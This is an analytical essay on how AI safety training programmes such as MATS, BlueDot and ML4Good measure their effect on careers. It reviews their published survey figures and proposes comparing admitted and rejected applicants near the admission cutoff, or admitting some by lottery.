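BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* tracks the careers of the 342 people offered a place on the course, which cost about £440 per student. Staff estimated from application forms that only 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety, then looked up everyone's later work on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs. This method doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and it shows how many people moved into the field after they applied. It can't show that the course caused those moves because, as Jamie Bernardi wrote in 2024, people take a course when the topic already interests them. But BlueDot could also have looked up the careers of the 108 people who applied in 2022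 and didn't get an offer, for comparison.

### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters reviewed what 17 training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program, publish about their results. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes. She used an AI tool for the first search and checked each figure against the live page. None of the programmes had published a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants, or announced before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats next to their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Several gave contradictory information on different pages, which she attributes to normal updating.

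The audit covers only what is public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of his programme, so the funder may know much more than outsiders do. But applicants choosing between MATS and LASR can't use private findings, and other researchers can't check them. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The funder saw that the 474 applicants varied widely in how they track their results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

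Thomas-Walters also found that the organisations with the most money tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, was the only one to publish an external assessment, the one by Arb Research. Kidd says the camp commissioned it because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer organisations had less reason to do so. This is plausible, and would mean that the programmes spending the most money face the least pressure to show that they work. MATS is a partial exception, since it is well funded and publishes a lot of data.

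The audit quickly led ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate, tries to estimate results for people who didn't answer, and includes a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before the survey but not before the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort.

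### What MATS alumni report

MATS's alumni survey from about 2024 had a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers. If "possibly" means a 25% chance, "probably" means a 75% chance, and MATS made no difference to the other 22%, then MATS was responsible for between about 20% of the publications (if all of the 78% answered "possibly") and about 59% (if they all answered "probably").

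The missing answers add more uncertainty. If alumni with publications replied at the same rate as everyone else, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what those who didn't reply would have said.

Some alumni thought MATS had mainly saved them time. It brought a publication forward by more than six months for 10% of them, and by one to six months for 14%. Two alumni described effects on research groups. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks something like Timaeus's main research agenda would have appeared anyway, but probably more than a year later.

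In the same report, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding, because people willing to do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field by another route. If so, MATS may be attributing to its training results that come from its choice of participants. However, alumni answered knowing how useful MATS had been. Someone with savings might also accept ten unpaid weeks with a good mentor, yet fail to enter the field without that mentor.

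Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at Pivotal at a third of the pay. Someone that determined might well have entered AI safety without the fellowship. But he might also have taken the Amazon job, in which case the fellowship changed his career.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would probably have been doing that winter if the programme didn't exist. About 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. So about 37% thought they would have done alignment research that winter anyway.

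A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Alumni chose whether to answer, so successful ones are probably overrepresented. MATS (2026) breaks down the results for 106 respondents, of whom about 64% reported at least one publication since the programme. The employment figures in the same table aren't credible. Together they imply that 81% worked at a frontier AI company and 95% at an AI safety organisation. For the most recent group, who had just finished the main programme, the figures are 100% and 94%. Some people could count in both categories, but the accompanying text gives a lower range of 50 to 80% or more for safety organisations, so the table probably contains a coding error.

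Respondents also chose from a list of ways MATS had helped them. They chose better research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS claims in its summary that connections and the CV dominate, which doesn't match these numbers, although the three kinds of help with getting hired total 75 mentions. The distinction matters because better skills improve the research a person can do, while a stronger CV may only put them ahead of another good candidate.

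### Two counterfactual questions

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters asks whether the person would have got the job anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If the answer to either question is yes, the programme has moved people around without enlarging the field. As a rough formula:

Researchers added = alumni hired × share who would not have entered otherwise × share of their jobs for which employers had nobody equally good

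A programme can have a high placement rate and still add few researchers to the field. Suppose that 48 of a programme's 60 fellows get jobs in AI safety, a placement rate of 80%. If 40% of those 48 would not have entered the field without the programme, and employers lacked an equally good candidate for 25% of the jobs, the programme has added 48 × 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 5 researchers. This calculation treats the two shares as independent and excludes any benefit from filling a job sooner or with someone slightly better.

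The last share may well be low for junior jobs. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes organisations that get 300 to 500 applicants per post, hire the best one and turn away many who are similarly capable. The share is probably higher for senior jobs, since employers report trouble finding people who can lead research.

Founders don't fit the formula because they create jobs. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, everyone it employs has a job partly because of MATS. A commenter on the audit added that many positions in AI safety don't exist until the fellows have finished, which makes it hard to tell whether a programme filled a job or helped to create it.

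Only employers can answer the second question. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was a note from 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. When someone is hired, a programme could ask the hiring manager who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if that person hadn't applied. Records of how long jobs stay vacant and how often employers re-advertise them would also help show whether good candidates are scarce.

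### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

After assembling more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, Chris Clay asked in January 2024 for someone to estimate what share of alumni would have entered the field without their fellowship. Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had done so, and proposed a regression discontinuity design to do it.

This method compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. They are probably very similar because, as the admission records suggest, selection is too noisy to separate them reliably. If the people just above the cutoff later do much better, the programme is the likely reason. The usual equation is:

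*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*X* − *c*) + *gD*(*X* − *c*) + error

*Y* is the outcome, such as whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. *X* is the application score and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for those below it. The number *a* is the expected outcome just below the cutoff. The slope *b* is the improvement in the outcome with each extra point among rejected applicants, and *g* allows for a different slope among admitted ones. The estimated effect of the programme is *τ*, the jump in the outcome at the cutoff.

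An invented programme scores applicants out of 100, admits everyone with 70 or more, and has equal numbers in each band:

| Score | Decision | Working on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | Rejected | 36% |
| 65–70 | Rejected | 40% |
| 70–75 | Admitted | 58% |
| 75–80 | Admitted | 62% |

Admitted applicants average 60% and rejected ones 38%, a difference of 22 percentage points. But within each group, applicants with higher scores also do better, by 4 percentage points per band. Extending the two trends to the cutoff gives 42% just below a score of 70 and 56% just above it, so *τ* is 14 points. The other 8 points come from admitting stronger applicants.

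Programmes already hold applicants' scores, and many career outcomes are public, so a study could use past rounds without changing anything for current fellows. Thomas-Walters notes that such a study would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data. Publishing the plan in advance would make it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and so would having the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know who got in.

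MATS has some of the data it would need to measure its effect on careers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) linked applications to a 584-entry tracker of alumni publications. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026), application data could tell a fellow who later published from one who didn't 72 to 78% of the time, though MATS tested this on the same data it used to build the model. Some of the people who publish after MATS were therefore already likely to publish, so comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect.

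The cutoffs at MATS are hard to use for measuring the fellowship's effect, though. In summer 2026, ordinary applicants who barely reached mentor review had almost no chance of a place, so comparing them with applicants who just missed that stage would show very little about that effect. Comparing people who received offers with people on the waiting list would be better, but their positions came from many mentors' separate rankings rather than a common score.

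Some rejected applicants will also join another fellowship, such as LASR, or get into MATS on their next attempt. The study would then measure the benefit of MATS over the other fellowship, or of getting in now rather than later, and could understate how useful fellowships are as a whole.

Competition for jobs can make a fellowship seem to add more people to the field than it does. Suppose that 20 equally good people want 10 jobs, and that the 10 who attend a fellowship get 8 of them. The fellowship seems to raise a person's chance of a job from 20% to 80%, but the field hires 10 people with or without it. Regression discontinuity can estimate only the effect on participants' chances of a job, not the effect on the number of people hired.

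### The number of people needed

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is:

People per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. With this many people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 180 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400.

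When about half of people have the outcome, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the invented programme's effect of 14 percentage points is 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 200 people per group. If each round has 20 people on each side of the cutoff who are similar enough to compare, one programme would need ten rounds, while five programmes together would need two. A full regression discontinuity study usually needs several times as many people, because it also has to estimate the slopes on each side of the cutoff. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, although a pooled result wouldn't show which programme works best.

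A study with 50 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 28 points or more, so it could easily miss the benefit of a worthwhile programme. A commenter worried that readers would take a failure to find an effect as proof that the programme had failed. To avoid this, researchers could report the whole range of effects that fit the data.

Bringing one more person into the field can be expensive even when a programme has a fairly large effect. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implied that one more place at MATS cost about $20,000 to $25,000 at the time. If the effect is 14 percentage points, bringing in one more person takes about seven extra places, which would cost $140,000 to $180,000. Dividing the same cost per place by an 80% placement rate gives only $25,000 to $31,000 per person placed.

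### Comparison studies elsewhere

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch research grants for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much research money as those just below it. They found no evidence that the winners' achievements with the first grant explained the gap. Part of it arose because those who narrowly missed out applied less often afterwards. A fellowship in AI safety could similarly help someone's career without improving their research, and a rejection could discourage an equally capable applicant.

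The contents of a programme may also matter. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) used the same method on Start-Up Chile, which supports new companies. They found no evidence that money and office space alone improved a company's results, but companies that also received training did better. An AI safety study might find a similar difference between a stipend and close mentoring, though companies and researchers may not benefit from the same things.

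The closest study Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism is by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who surveyed people who had and hadn't attended a regional conference. They compared how much each group changed over time, which removes any fixed difference between the groups, but the comparison would still be biased if attendees were already becoming more involved. The conferences had an admissions process, but the study did not use it to find a comparison group.

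Some programmes that change people's careers can be tested in randomised trials. Malengo, which supports Ugandan students in Germany, has early results from one, and 89% of its students answered its September 2025 survey.

### Speed, mentors and exceptional people

Kidd objects that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would get there eventually. He expects AGI within a few years, while the most important results of a fellowship take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replies that speed is easy to measure, because researchers can compare how long admitted and rejected applicants take to find their first job. A study that checked only after three years might miss faster entry, so studies should record outcomes at several dates. Researchers can also use earlier cohorts despite the delay in results, because people who applied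 in summer 2024 already have two years of later work to look up.

Kidd's second objection is that mentors choose the fellows. Mentors volunteer their time, the best ones want only the strongest applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. This is a good argument against assigning fellows at random, but a study of past rounds wouldn't change which fellows mentors get.

He also doubts that an outside evaluator could judge the most important outcome, a reduction in the risk from AI, because nobody can observe it directly and researchers disagree about which work helps. A job at a safety organisation is a crude measure, but programmes already advertise placement rates, and comparing these with the rates for rejected applicants would make them more informative.

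Other commenters pointed out that selection itself helps employers, even if fellows learn nothing. An organisation with hundreds of applications can save time by looking first at people MATS or LASR chose. Employers could estimate the value of this by saying what they would otherwise have spent to find the same person.

A harder objection to studying people near the cutoff is that most of a programme's value may come from a few exceptional people, whom such a study would leave out. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, guesses that the best 3 participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answers that exceptional people are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to those who barely get in.

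Her answer works only if the differences in impact aren't too large. Suppose an exceptional person does as much good as 20 ordinary researchers, and a fellowship raises that person's chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%. The expected gain is 0.05 × 20, or one ordinary researcher. For an ordinary fellow near the cutoff, an increase of 14 percentage points gives an expected gain of only 0.14 researchers. Nobody has measured how much impact differs between fellows, so a disappointing result near the cutoff would be a reason not to add places, but not necessarily to close the programme.

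### Admission by lottery

Some commenters proposed drawing lots among applicants of nearly equal merit. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual and fill the remaining places at random from the next-strongest applicants. If MATS did this for 60 places among 120 applicants in each of its three annual rounds, after a year it could compare 180 admitted applicants with 180 rejected ones. That would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, though 60 is about half of the places in a round.

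Supporters argue that the ranking of strong applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery among them is fair as long as the programme explains it beforehand. Opponents think that a first and a second choice can differ greatly, and that it would be unfair for the best applicant to lose a draw. Programmes can meet much of this objection by admitting their favourites before the draw.

One commenter suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate that they had qualified. This would soften the rejection. If employers took the certificate seriously, it would also give both groups similar proof of selection, so any remaining difference in their careers would come mostly from the fellowship itself, including the mentor's reference.

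MATS could also let mentors choose as before, but with the option of tossing a coin when they are equally happy with two candidates. Mentors would rarely do this with an applicant they thought exceptional, so even this trial would provide little evidence about the people who may matter most.
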